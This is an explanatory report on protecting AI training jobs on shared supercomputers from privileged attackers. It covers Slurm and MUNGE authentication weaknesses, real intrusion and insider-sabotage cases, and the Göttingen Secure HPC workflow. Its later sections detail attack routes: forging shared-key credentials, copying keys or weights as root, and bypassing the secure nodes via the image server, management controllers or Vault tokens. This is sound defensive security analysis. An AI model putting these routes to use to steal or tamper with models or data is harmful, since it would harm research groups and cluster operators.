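# Protecting AI training jobs from compromised system administrators on shared high-performance computing

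## How a shared cluster runs a training job, and what an administrator can reach

A high-performance computing (HPC) cluster is a set of computers joined by a network fast enough for one program to run across hundreds or thousands of them at once. Universities, national laboratories and public computing centres run these clusters for many research groups, because few groups could pay for one alone. Clusters have traditionally run simulations, such as weather models. Supercomputers now also train very large AI models, as Hoefler, Jones and colleagues (2024) note in *XaaS*, a proposal for merging HPC with cloud computing. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained the open language model Apertus on the centre's machine, Alps. The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Poro, a model for Finnish and English, on LUMI in Finland.

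Administrators of a shared cluster have to install software, replace broken parts and kill runaway jobs, so they hold root, the Linux account that can read and change everything on a machine. A research group with confidential data or a valuable model has to trust administrators it may never have met, and trust that nobody has stolen their passwords. A privileged attacker is anyone who has root or equivalent rights, whether through an exploit, stolen credentials or employment.

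Cluster operators are fairly open about how much administrators can reach. *Introduction to data confidentiality* (Francois, 2025), a training session for users of Belgian university clusters, says root has "god-like powers" and that guaranteed confidentiality would need major changes to the infrastructure. Official guidance has started to mention models as well as data. In May, the US standards institute NIST (2026) adapted 60 of its general security controls to HPC, citing the need to protect AI models as one reason.

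### One job, from the login node to its last checkpoint

*High-Performance Computing Security*, a NIST guide by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), gives the standard description of a cluster. It divides the machine into access, management, computing and storage zones, and a training job involves all four.

A training job begins on a login node, the shared machine where users upload data and submit jobs. Even ordinary users can often see which commands others have typed and which jobs they have submitted. An administrator with root access can read every uploaded file and can replace the programs users run with versions that log passphrases typed on the node.

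The researcher then writes a batch job, a script that runs later unattended, and submits it to the scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. On most clusters discussed here, the scheduler is Slurm, and its controller runs on a management node. Hoefler and colleagues describe how schedulers reorder the queue to keep the machine full, fitting small jobs into the gaps that big ones leave. The training job may start at three in the morning, when nobody is there to enter a password, so any secret it needs must already be on the cluster or arrive there automatically. Francois lists this among the basic obstacles to encryption on a cluster. While the job waits, Slurm's controller keeps a copy of the script and, by default, of the submitting shell's environment variables, where many people keep access tokens. Root on the controller can read both and can edit the script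 before it starts.

When the job's turn comes, Slurm starts it on a group of compute nodes. Many of these nodes have no disk for the operating system, so they load it over the network from an image server. Anyone with root on the image server can add a program to the image, and every node will run it from its next boot. An administrator may not need to wait for a reboot, because a configuration service regularly compares running nodes with a central database and corrects any difference. Guo and colleagues say that sites often let fewer administrators into that service than into the rest of the management zone. The management network also reaches a small controller inside each server that works independently of the server's processor and operating system. An administrator can use this controller to switch the server off or install a different operating system remotely.

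The job's program loads software provided by the site, such as compilers, mathematics libraries and the library that carries messages between nodes. Site staff usually build these once in a shared directory. If root replaces one with a doctored version, the job loads that version. Users can depend less on the site's software by using a container, which packages a program with all the software it needs and runs it partly isolated from the host. The isolation protects the host by limiting what the program can access, but it gives the program almost no protection from the host's root, who starts the container runtime and can inspect everything that runs under it.

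During training, the model's weights (the numbers it learns) sit in GPU memory and batches of data stream through main memory. On Linux, root can attach to any process as a debugger does, stop it, and read or change its memory. Reading GPU memory takes a little more work, but root controls the driver and libraries through which the program reaches the GPU, and can make the program copy the weights back to main memory. Some data may also remain in memory and on GPUs after the job ends, where the next ordinary user could read it without root access. Guo and colleagues warn about this leftover data and recommend that sites reset GPUs and reboot nodes between users.

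At every training step, the GPUs combine their results by sending corrections to the weights across the interconnect, the fast network between nodes. The interconnect is fast partly because a network card can read and write another machine's memory directly, bypassing the operating system's kernel and its security checks. Traffic on it is normally unencrypted. At a NIST workshop in 2023, Xin Yuan of Florida State University presented research on CryptMPI, an encrypted version of the usual message-passing library. The workshop's record, *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2023), also includes a remark by Ryan Adamson of the Oak Ridge supercomputing centre that HPC designers often treat security as an afterthought.

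The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume, to the parallel file system. All nodes share this storage, which also holds the dataset. One would expect ordinary file permissions to help here.

### Why file permissions give way

Linux records the owner of a file as a number, the user ID. In most HPC file systems, as Guo and colleagues explain, the operating system of the node that has mounted the file system checks the user's identity, and the storage servers do not. If a server receives a request to read a file as user 1042, it acts on it. An attacker who controls a machine that can mount the file system therefore has complete control of everything stored there.

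Administrators have long had a partial remedy called root squash. The server treats any request from root (user ID 0) as coming from an anonymous user with no rights, so root on a compute node cannot open Alice's dataset directly. But root can become any other user with a single command and no password. After `su alice`, the node sends requests under Alice's user ID that are indistinguishable from her own. Root squash still guards against accidents and lazy attackers. Some sites also require a cryptographic ticket from each user, but Alice's running job needs her ticket on the node, where root can copy it.

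Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many storage systems already encrypt whole disks or file systems with one key, which helps if a disk goes missing but does not separate users. With a key per user or per group, according to Guo and colleagues, even a system administrator cannot read the data, because the administrator does not have the key. This protection holds while the file is in storage, but a training job has to read its data unencrypted, so the key must reach the compute node. On an ordinary node, root can read the key out of memory. Most systems built to resist privileged attackers are attempts to get around this problem.

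### One secret key on every node

The way a cluster's machines recognise each other's users has the same weakness. When Alice submits a job from the login node, Slurm's controller, which runs on a different machine, must verify that the request came from her. It usually does this with MUNGE, a small authentication service that runs on every node.

Alice's submit command asks the MUNGE daemon on the login node for a credential. The daemon learns from the operating system which user is asking. It writes the user ID, the group ID and the time into a message $m$, computes an authentication code over it,

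$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m),$$

and encrypts the result. The controller gives the credential to its own MUNGE daemon, which decrypts it, computes the code again with the same key $k$, and accepts the message if the two codes agree. All this requires that both machines know $k$. In fact all hosts in the cluster must hold the same key, as SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, the documentation from the company that develops Slurm, spells out.

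Nodes check credentials with the same key that creates them, so any node that can verify Alice's credential can also forge one. A digital signature avoids this because the signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

An attacker with root on one node can thus pose as any user in two ways. The easier way is to switch to Alice's account and request a credential from the local daemon, which will issue it. The other is to read the key file, which is hidden from ordinary users but not from root, and forge credentials on any machine that can reach the cluster's services. With a forged credential, the attacker can submit jobs as Alice, cancel hers, or run a program under her name that reads her files. Slurm also accepts jobs from root and runs them as root unless the site forbids it, so an attacker who controls one compute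 node can use it to reach the rest. Guo and colleagues write that root on a compute node may be equivalent to root on all systems, depending on configuration.

Francois shows users how to send each other a password with MUNGE, encoded so that only the named recipient can decode it. Even the account that encoded the password can't decode it. But he also tells users that root on the cluster can impersonate any user, so root could impersonate the recipient and decode the password.

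An attacker may not need to start with root access. NIST's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail* (2026), published in February, describes a flaw in MUNGE versions 0.5 to 0.5.17. A local attacker could send the daemon a message with an oversized address field, corrupt its memory and extract key material. The attacker could then impersonate any user, including root, to every service that relies on MUNGE. Version 0.5.18 fixes the flaw. Sites that had been running an older version also had reason to change the key, since an attacker who had already copied it could still use it after the update.

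Since version 23.11, Slurm has had its own alternative to MUNGE for authentication, but SchedMD also requires one shared key on all hosts for this method. Since version 24.05, a site can list several keys in one file, but the feature is meant to let the site replace a key without restarting the whole cluster at once. The file may name only one algorithm, HS256, which, like MUNGE, uses the same secret to create and check credentials. Ubuntu's *Cryptography and authentication* documents a packaged HPC system that uses the newer method, and all Slurm nodes in that system share a key.

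Slurm can also encrypt its internal traffic with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and each daemon can then have its own certificate. This helps against someone listening on the network, but it doesn't stop this attack. SchedMD's *TLS* describes the encryption as a separate setting and never as a substitute for the shared authentication key, and an attacker with root on a node can read that node's certificate key. Changing keys frequently shortens the life of a stolen key, but it doesn't help while the attacker still has root on a node that receives the new one.

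Administrators at the German research centre GSI write in their notes, *Slurm* (2015, last revised October 2025), that configuration management typically distributes the key. On such a site, whoever controls the configuration server also has the key, even before it reaches the nodes.

### Four attackers

Root is a set of access rights that different kinds of people can hold. Four kinds matter here, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

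*A user who has gained root* starts with an ordinary account and exploits a software flaw. Clusters are exposed to this because they let users compile and run their own code. Prompt patching helps a great deal, but as Francois points out, frequent updates make it harder to keep the machine running. This attacker typically controls one login or compute node at first. The file system and the shared key may then give them access to much more of the cluster, but they can't reach the image server or the management network until they find a route.

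*An intruder with an administrator's credentials* logs in as the administrator would, through the login node and then through a guarded gateway into the management zone, without using an exploit that could be patched. Such intrusions have happened on real clusters more than once. A second login factor stops many attempts, and alert colleagues may notice an administrator working from an unusual location.

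An administrator acting in bad faith passes every login check because the login is genuine. They also know where the logs are and have a plausible reason to be on any machine at any hour. A site can split duties so that no one person controls all of the images, keys and logs, though small teams struggle to do this. Guo and colleagues also count honest mistakes as insider threats. A careless administrator with root access can destroy a dataset as thoroughly as a malicious one.

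*A person with hands on the hardware* may have no account on the cluster. Technicians, contractors and couriers can remove a disk, plug in a device, or replace a part. With more skill, they can tap the wires between a processor and its memory. Some processors can encrypt memory and provide proof of which software they have started. These protections are a serious obstacle to a remote root user, but a weaker one to someone with a probe and a few hours alone with the machine.

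### What a training job has to lose

A large training run puts more than its dataset on the cluster. The table lists the main items and where an administrator with root access would look for them.

| Item | Where it lies | What a thief gains | What a saboteur can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Parallel file system; main memory during the run | Personal, licensed or expensively cleaned data | Add or alter examples to change what the model learns |
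| Code and settings | Home directory, job script, container | The training method | Change the method, or what the job saves and where |
| Weights | GPU memory; checkpoints | A working model | Damage the model or alter its behaviour |
| Optimizer state | GPU memory; checkpoints | With the weights, the means to continue the run | Make the run unstable after a restart |
| Checkpoints | Parallel file system | Weights and optimizer state in one place | Replace or delete them |
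| Credentials | Environment variables, home directory, memory | Entry to the team's other systems | Act there in the researcher's name |

The optimizer state of Adam, a common optimizer, includes two running averages for every weight, which Adam uses to decide how far to move the weight at the next step. Typically, the working weights take 2 bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weights and the two averages together take another 12 bytes per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 140 gigabytes for the working weights and 840 gigabytes for the rest. Someone who only wants to run the stolen model needs to copy just the working weights, a seventh of the full checkpoint.

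An attacker may want to steal these things, tamper with them, or disrupt the work, and each aim calls for a different defence. Theft may go unnoticed because the original stays in place. Encryption is the natural defence against theft, but it has to cover data at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use in a machine's memory during computation. Francois tells his users that data in transit are always encrypted, that encrypting data at rest is their own responsibility, and that encrypting data in use is very difficult. His claim about data in transit is true of the connection to the login node, which runs over SSH, but that does not show that traffic on the interconnect is encrypted.

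Guo and colleagues recommend detecting tampering by hashing, which means computing a short fingerprint of each file and checking later that it still matches. This catches corruption and clumsy attackers, but a root user who changes the file can also change the stored fingerprint. If the owner signs the fingerprint with a private key that never touches the cluster, root can't replace it with a valid one. However, some program still has to check the signature, and an attacker with root on the node where it runs can make it report success.

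Disruption is the hardest threat to prevent with cryptography, because an administrator who cannot read a job can still cancel it, deny it nodes or delete its files. Deletion does more damage here than in most offices because, as Guo and colleagues note, clusters often have too much user data to back up and leave users to keep their own copies. If a team has stored its checkpoints only on the cluster, an administrator can erase weeks of training with one command.

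## Intrusions and insider abuse on shared clusters

Police notices, court rulings and accounts from people who cleaned up afterwards show how attackers have reached shared clusters. Most attackers seem to have wanted computing time. Their access rights are often harder to establish than the damage they did.

### The May 2020 intrusions

An attack hit ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, on 11 May 2020, and the service was still offline most of a week later, as Duo's *Attacks knock supercomputing sites offline* reported. Other centres announced security incidents within days. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, systems in Dresden and Freiburg, and the Swiss national centre that later helped to train Apertus.

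The most detailed account, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), reconstructs the University of Bath's response almost hour by hour. James Davenport led that response. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 3,000 processor cores to ARCHER's 120,000 and about 400 users, half of them students. He believes the attackers came to Bath from other centres where Bath's researchers also had accounts.

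They could do this because of the way researchers log in. A user of SSH, the standard program for remote login, can create a pair of keys, copy the public key to every machine she uses, and keep the private key to herself. Anyone who obtains the private key can log in as her. She can protect it with a passphrase, but SSH doesn't require one, and a cluster's administrators can't tell whether she set one. Some users store private keys on the cluster to move data between centres. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, and there is often a settings file with her usernames on them. Davenport describes these two files as exactly what an attacker would want.

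An intruder who can read one home directory may thus find both a key and the addresses where it works. With root on a login node, the intruder could collect keys to several more centres. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes an advisory in which the security team of EGI, a federation of European research data centres, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another" with stolen SSH credentials.

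The warning reached Bath late on 11 May, in an e-mail with a weak subject line. By the following night, the team knew that attackers had got into Balena, though its system administrator saw no sign that they had become root. On the afternoon of 13 May, the administrator concluded that they had compromised the machine after all and took it offline. Just before midnight, Bath received findings from another centre, where the intruder had gained root and left two files, one that opened a root shell and another that was probably a kit for altering logs. Computing relays a separate report of root access in at least one case. The evidence at Bath was weaker. On 19 May, Davenport told a senior colleague that the attackers had made preparations, but that there was no evidence either way about whether they had taken anything.

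Balena stayed offline until 22 May. Bath made everyone who had used it between 3 and 15 May change their passwords, because the attackers might have installed a program to collect them. The team had been trying to build a newer release of the operating system, but it did not know which flaw the attackers had used, so it could not tell whether that release fixed it. The team updated the old release instead and reopened the machine.

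Sources still disagree about which flaw the attackers exploited. According to Silicon UK, the security company Cado thought it was a Linux vulnerability catalogued in 2019. Davenport wrote in June 2026 that people outside classified circles still did not know the method, and that it seemed to have been a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix existed at the time. Both could be right about different machines. Prompt patching would have stopped the attackers from becoming root if they used the 2019 vulnerability, but not if they used a zero-day.

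The University of Bath updated its cluster only about once a year, because jobs could run for up to a week and emptying the machine for an update could take a week or more. A centre that kept strictly to such a schedule could leave this February's MUNGE flaw open for months. Bath's next cluster had paired head nodes, which allow staff to update one while the other keeps working.

The motive is uncertain too. EGI's security team found software that mined the cryptocurrency Monero, and in one incident the attackers had set it to run only at night to avoid notice. EGI (2020) had no evidence that the attacks had reached its own federation's data centres. Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage. In the LRZ interview *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, head of the Leibniz centre, called mining an unproven hypothesis and saw no evidence for blaming China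 either.

Kranzlmüller also doubted that the attackers had come for the research. He argued that the data and algorithms were so specialised that outsiders would struggle to use them, and that researchers publish such results anyway. This argument is reasonable for a climate simulation but much weaker for a trained model, because a thief can run the model as it is and its owners may never intend to publish its weights.

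Of the four attackers, these intruders best match the user who has gained root. They got in with stolen logins, but at Bath the logins belonged to researchers, and the attackers still needed a software flaw to go further. A second login factor would have made logging in with stolen credentials harder, but it would not have fixed the flaw.

European centres had a precedent in the Stakkato intrusions of the mid-2000s, in which the attacker also used stolen logins to move from site to site. Those intrusions hit the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and supercomputing centres funded by the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

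### A contractor who mined cryptocurrency

In January 2018, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor to archive data and support software. The job gave him access to its servers and supercomputers, and he modified data on them to mine cryptocurrency for himself. The Australian Federal Police's notice of his sentence, *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), reports that he made about A$9,400 and that the cost to the machines was at least A$76,000.

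CSIRO noticed that something was seriously impairing its systems and called the police. Police searched the man's home in March 2018, about two months after he started work. He pleaded guilty in February 2020 to unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of unpaid work.

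This case is close to that of an administrator acting in bad faith. The police do not specify whether he had root access, but someone who archives other people's data usually needs permission to read it. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2020) notes that the Royal Australian Navy and a cardiac research institute also used the two supercomputers. The prosecution concerned only the mining. He was caught because mining continuously uses a lot of processor time, which other users notice. If he had copied a dataset instead, CSIRO might not have noticed any impairment.

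### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of sabotaged model training took place at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in its commercial technology team that summer. It denied that he had affected its online services or other commercial projects, and called a story about 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). Wency Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August.

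ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. The ruling also took away all his wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which says Bloomberg's reporters saw the ruling. ByteDance appealed, and ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported in mid-October 2026 that the appeal was still pending.

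In October 2026, the intern, Keyu Tian, admitted on a podcast that he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, using code he had asked GPT to write. He said he did it because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and the team's managers had failed to act.

Former colleagues responded with a long document signed by three people. They describe about four months of disruption to two projects, including Goku, a video model that had become a priority for the company. They say that on 30 July 2024 they found altered code in the training software on one machine, and that only its owners and Tian had logged in to it, according to the login records. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when ifeng published its report on the dispute.

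It is unclear whether he ever had administrator rights. ByteDance has not publicly said that he did, and the reports of the ruling do not mention it. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) relays his former colleagues' allegation that he logged in to a machine he was not authorized to use and raised his privileges. This is one side's account and not a court's finding.

Linux normally lets ordinary users stop only their own programs. Stopping a colleague's program requires root, a shared account, or some file or setting that both users can change. By Tian's account, the other intern was also stopping people's jobs, so perhaps the whole team had this power and nobody had to break in to get it. If the colleagues are right, Tian was a user who had gained root. If not, he may have been an ordinary user on a cluster with very weak separation between users, and defences against root would have been irrelevant.

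When a few machines in a large training job malfunction, the cause could be hardware, data, settings or code. Engineers have to rule these out one at a time, often by restarting the job and waiting. Goku's engineers say they did this from May to July. Even after a change that seemed to work, they could not be sure they had fixed the problem. A saboteur who causes occasional failures can hide among the ordinary breakdowns of a big cluster. The search would probably be harder still on a public machine, where the research team doesn't run the hardware and can't inspect the administrators' logs.

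### An engineer whose old account still worked

A less famous case in Beijing involves a clear misuse of root on an AI cluster. In the summer of 2024, a technology company told one department three times to move its data to a new cluster and warned that the department would lose its rights on the old one. An algorithm engineer in the department acknowledged the notice. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster anyway, with the same account and password.

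According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), he then looked for his own department's files and found none. He tried to list the files of another department, which developed AI games, but the system was slow to respond. So he used the highest administrator rights to start deleting everything in that directory, and left work for the day. The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. By then it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material collected over several years and models the games department had built itself, and the department's training had stopped.

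At that average rate, a little over 5 terabytes an hour, a full checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model (about 980 gigabytes) would take about eleven minutes to transfer.

The engineer claimed he had thought the data were useless. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power without permission, and concluded that he was making room for the acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court dismissed his appeal. It was Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

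He counts as an administrator acting in bad faith, even though his job was to build models, because his employer had given him root access and had not revoked it. Closing his account on time would have kept him out, and a backup on a system where he had no rights would have limited the damage. Encryption would not have stopped the deletion.

Outsiders also attack AI servers. Police in Mianyang, Sichuan province, took action against nine suspected members of a gang that broke into a company's AI servers, stole keys and sold them (ITHome, *窃取医院专家号、篡改加油机数据，公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪 10 起典型案例*, 2026). The brief police summary does not show what access rights the gang gained.

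### Why malicious administrators seldom appear in public cases

In Australia a machine slowed down, at ByteDance training runs failed, and in Beijing files disappeared. An administrator can copy a checkpoint without causing any of these visible effects. Kranzlmüller said in 2020 that his centre would notice at once if someone moved large amounts of data out without first consulting the scientists. That may be true of an outsider, but an administrator may run the monitoring. The working weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes, which would hardly stand out at a centre where users routinely transfer terabytes. An administrator with root access can also alter the logs, as the intruders of 2020 were apparently equipped to do.

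An organisation that discovers an intrusion or insider abuse may keep it quiet. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and spoke about him publicly only after the rumours in October. None of the centres on Computing's list had disclosed technical details of the 2020 attacks. At Bath, a deputy director approved an announcement with its reference to SSH keys removed, although the attack had probably spread through stolen keys. The warning from the Jülich supercomputing centre reached ARCHER in Edinburgh only after passing through the German and then the British branch of Cray, the manufacturer. Davenport complains that Britain's regional centres kept information among themselves. The 2020 attacks came from outsiders, and a centre can report such attacks without much shame. It has less reason to publicise abuse by someone it hired and trusted with root access.

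Even the cases that reach a court can be hard to recognise as abuse by administrators. The Australian contractor's offence was modifying data without authorisation, and the Beijing engineer's was damaging a computer information system. Neither offence depends on whether the offender had root access, so a count of malicious administrators based on the names of offences would miss both cases. None of these people is known to have copied a model's weights, but because such cases are easy to miss, this is only weak evidence about how often administrators do so.

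## Secure HPC at Göttingen: an encrypted and signed job, step by step

Staff at GWDG, the joint computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, built Secure HPC for researchers who need a shared cluster but have data, often medical, that nobody else on it may see. *A Secure Workflow for Shared HPC Systems* (Nolte, Sarmiento Sabater et al., 2022) describes the first version, for jobs that fit on one node. *Secure HPC* (Nolte, Spicher et al., 2023) extends it to jobs on several nodes and strengthens some of the defences.

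Both papers assume that an attacker already has root on the login nodes and the ordinary compute nodes, or can pose as any user there. They add that even a legitimate administrator should not be completely trusted.

GWDG still offers the service. Krey (2026) said in a March talk, *HPC bei der GWDG in Göttingen*, that GWDG had adapted it to other critical data besides medical records. KISSKI, an AI service centre at GWDG, offers a hardened partition with NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs for training and inference (*Secure HPC Partition*).

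### Why the job script needed protection

GWDG users once delivered decryption keys to their jobs by hand. They submitted a job that only reserved a secure node, waited for it to start, logged in to the node, copied their keys there and launched the real work. Sarmiento Sabater tried to remove the wait in a student project supervised by Nolte, *Secure End-to-End Workflows using Containers in HPC* (2021).

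He moved the keys to a separate server running Vault, a program for storing secrets. A job then needed a credential to fetch its keys. In his first design, every secure node held a permanent Vault access token, and any user who extracted it could have fetched everyone's keys. In his second design, each user put a single-use token in her own job script. Vault can wrap one token inside another and will unwrap it only once, so if a thief uses Alice's token first, her job fails and she has reason to investigate.

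HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, warns its users about this kind of arrangement. A job that fetches keys from an outside service needs credentials for that service, which are stored in clear text in the user's home directory. HLRS considers the arrangement more complex but no more secure.

Sarmiento Sabater found an attack on his own design that confirms this. An attacker with root access on the login node copies Alice's script while her job is waiting, adds a line that saves her keys to a readable file, and submits the altered script under her name. The fake job does no real computing, so the attacker can request very few resources for it, and it will probably start before Alice's. It runs on a genuine secure node with a genuine token, so Vault releases the keys. Alice's job then fails, but by then the attacker has the keys and the data. Sarmiento Sabater concluded that the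 workflow did not provide the desired security, and that users would have to encrypt their scripts and prove who had submitted them. The 2022 paper added both measures.

### The eight steps

1. On her own computer, Alice puts her dataset into a LUKS volume, an encrypted file that Linux can mount as an ordinary file system once it has the key. She makes a second, empty volume for the results and encrypts the container that holds her software. She then encrypts the batch script with the secure node's public key and signs the encrypted text with her own private key.

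2. She uploads the encrypted files to the cluster's shared storage. The keys go to Vault over a separate connection that does not pass through the cluster. Root on a login node or a storage server can copy the files but cannot read them.

3. She submits the script to Slurm in the usual way. Slurm needs no modification. It insists on a valid shell script, so the readable part is one command, `decrypt_and_execute`, followed by a block of encrypted text. Root on Slurm's controller can no longer find a token in the stored copy.

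4. Slurm allocates a secure node. It looks only at the user ID, so an attacker posing as Alice gets this far too.

5. The node checks the signature. Slurm lets a site run its own program, called a prolog, on a node before any of the user's code. GWDG's prolog compares the script that arrived with the signature file Alice uploaded beside it, using her public key. A forged or edited script fails here.

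6. The node decrypts the script with its private key. Ordinary compute nodes don't have this key, so if Alice sends the job to the wrong partition by mistake, she gives nothing away.

7. The decrypted script contains the single-use token, which the node exchanges for the keys. A proxy in front of Vault accepts uploads of keys from anywhere but releases keys only to the network addresses of secure nodes. If the node can't fetch the keys, it kills the job.

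8. The node mounts the volumes and starts the container. Inside the container, only the encrypted volumes are writable and all other shared storage is read-only, which prevents a careless program from leaving a temporary file in clear text. When the job ends, the node unmounts the volumes and deletes the keys. Alice downloads the results and opens them at home.

Scripts on Alice's computer automate most of this, and the procedure adds only seconds to a job. GWDG's *Use Cases & Requirements* still recommends combining small computations into long batch jobs, because every submission needs fresh encryption and new tokens. The same page lists deep learning on medical data as a good fit.

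### Forged jobs and stolen tokens

The 2021 attack now fails for two reasons. An attacker with root on the login node can still become Alice and get a MUNGE credential in her name, but cannot sign a job as her because her signing key is on her own computer. The attacker also cannot insert a line into her script, because only the secure node can read it.

The attacker can still submit Alice's script unchanged, and its signature will be valid. The node then runs Alice's job and writes the results to a volume that only she can open, so the attacker learns nothing. Her own submission later fails because the token is gone, so she loses some time.

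Nolte and colleagues let a site either cancel the job or quarantine the node after a failed signature check. If the site chooses quarantine, an attacker who can pose as an authorised user could send unsigned scripts until every secure node was out of service.

They also considered asking the user for a second login factor at each submission. The scheduler would have to support that, whereas the signature check works with any scheduler that can run a program before the job.

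A thief who obtained a token would still have to use it from the right address. Nolte and colleagues discuss an attacker who forges a secure node's address as the sender. Vault would send its reply to the real node, so the attacker would never receive it. This is correct for an attacker who can forge an address but can't redirect traffic. However, a network address doesn't prove which machine is using it or what software that machine runs. Someone who controls the switches, or who can start another machine under a secure node's address while the real node is off, could receive the reply.

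They also recommend short-lived tokens, but a job on a busy cluster may wait for days, and its token has to last at least that long.

The single-use rule detects token theft only if the thief uses the token, and it doesn't prevent the theft. If an attacker instead waits for Alice's job to fetch the keys and then copies them from the node's memory, Vault's record looks normal. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping everyone else off the node.

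### The hardened node

Sarmiento Sabater writes that buying new processors that encrypt memory was not viable, so GWDG gave each user or group a whole machine for a time. Each of these secure nodes is an ordinary compute node that starts from a special system image.

The image has no SSH service. On a normal cluster, users can log in over SSH to any node running their job, and the node admits them based on their user ID, which root can assume. The firewall blocks almost all other traffic. Services that have to listen for connections accept them only from a known counterpart, which for Slurm's daemon is the machine running Slurm's controller.

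Swap, which lets Linux move data from memory to disk when memory runs short, is off because it could write Alice's decrypted data to a local drive. The site's shared software is part of the image, so someone with root access elsewhere on the cluster can't alter it. GWDG also turns off its usual monitoring because it would add another service to the node.

This makes the work less convenient for the staff. Sarmiento Sabater says they cannot see problems on a secure node and have to wait for a user to complain, by which point the node may have been failing for quite some time.

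A member of the group that has the node could still exploit a flaw in Linux and become root on it. Nolte and colleagues accept this because the attacker would gain only data they were already allowed to see. That holds only if nothing the attacker does on the node gives them access to another group's data, so GWDG restarts the node between groups and uses a separate key pair for each. If groups shared a key pair, an attacker from one group could copy the node's private key and later use it to read another group's scripts.

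The signature check also depends on Slurm's configuration, which makes the node run the prolog. If the configuration is part of the image, root on the controller can't change it. But Slurm can also have nodes fetch their configuration from the controller. If a site copied this design and used that mode, the controller's administrator could switch the check off.

### Can legitimate administrators get in?

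Tabougua's *Secure HPC*, an undated set of GWDG slides, says that even legitimate administrators would not get access to the data and that only the user decides who can. The University of Münster offers a simpler scheme, in which MUNGE carries the user's password to the compute node, but its *Data Encryption* warns that system administrators know MUNGE's shared secret and can decrypt the password.

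To read Alice's dataset, an administrator needs the key to her LUKS volume. Copies of the key are on her computer, in Vault and, while the job runs, in the secure node's memory. Vault releases the key to anyone with a valid token and a permitted address. The token is inside the encrypted script, which the node's private key decrypts. An administrator with root on the login nodes, the storage servers or the ordinary compute nodes has none of these. That administrator can delete Alice's files but can't read them, so Tabougua's claim is true in this case.

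The private key, however, is part of the system image. Nolte and colleagues state that the design assumes the image server and the user's desktop computer are secure, and GWDG's *Getting Started* repeats both assumptions to users. Cryptography cannot stop someone with root on the image server from reading the private key, or from adding a program to the image that copies data out during the job.

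GWDG restricts access to the image server. In the 2022 version, administrators reached it from the admin node, the machine where they normally log in, after an extra authorization such as a second factor. In the 2023 version, the image server accepts no connections from the admin node. Krey adds that staff now administer critical systems only from dedicated workstations and that GWDG protects its central logs against manipulation. These measures are good defences against an intruder with a stolen password but do much less to stop an employee whose job is to maintain the images.

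#### The boot network

Secure nodes get their image through an admin node in the outer management zone, which reads it from the image server. Nolte and colleagues see this as a protection because only the image server can write to the images, so an attacker who breaks into the cluster manager can't corrupt them.

That protects the master copy, but an administrator with root access on the admin node can still find the private key by reading the image. The same administrator could also send the node an altered image and leave the original untouched. Later in the 2023 paper, Nolte and colleagues say that the boot network must be trusted too, in addition to the two assumptions they state at the start.

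With Secure Boot, a machine's firmware starts only software with an approved signature. In March, Krey listed it as the next step for GWDG's HPC systems. It would make an altered image harder to start, provided the chain of checks covered the whole image and not only the kernel. It would not hide a private key from an administrator who can read the image.

Neither paper discusses the remote management controller inside each server, which still works when SSH is off. An administrator could use it to restart a secure node from their own image. The node would keep its network address, and with a private key copied from the genuine image, it could decrypt the next script and fetch the keys.

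#### The key server

Vault encrypts the keys it stores. A site can also disable Vault's root token, which gives unrestricted access, and Sarmiento Sabater suggested that restoring it in production should take three keys, each held by a different person. These measures stop a single administrator from simply looking up a user's keys.

The keys still pass through the server's memory unencrypted. He noted that an attacker with root on the machine could read them there, and that perhaps only administrators could do so. The proxy in front of Vault has the same weakness. It has to decrypt the connection to distinguish uploads from downloads, which it treats differently, so it also handles the keys in clear text.

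The list of permitted addresses does little to stop an administrator either. GWDG can switch nodes between ordinary and secure use with a script on the admin node that also updates the proxy's list. Anyone who can run or edit that script can add another machine to the list.

According to *Getting Started*, an administrator gives each new user a Vault token. In the 2021 prototype, a user's token could create further tokens that could read her keys. If the service still works this way, an administrator who kept a copy of Alice's token could create a reading token, add a permitted address and fetch her keys without accessing the image server.

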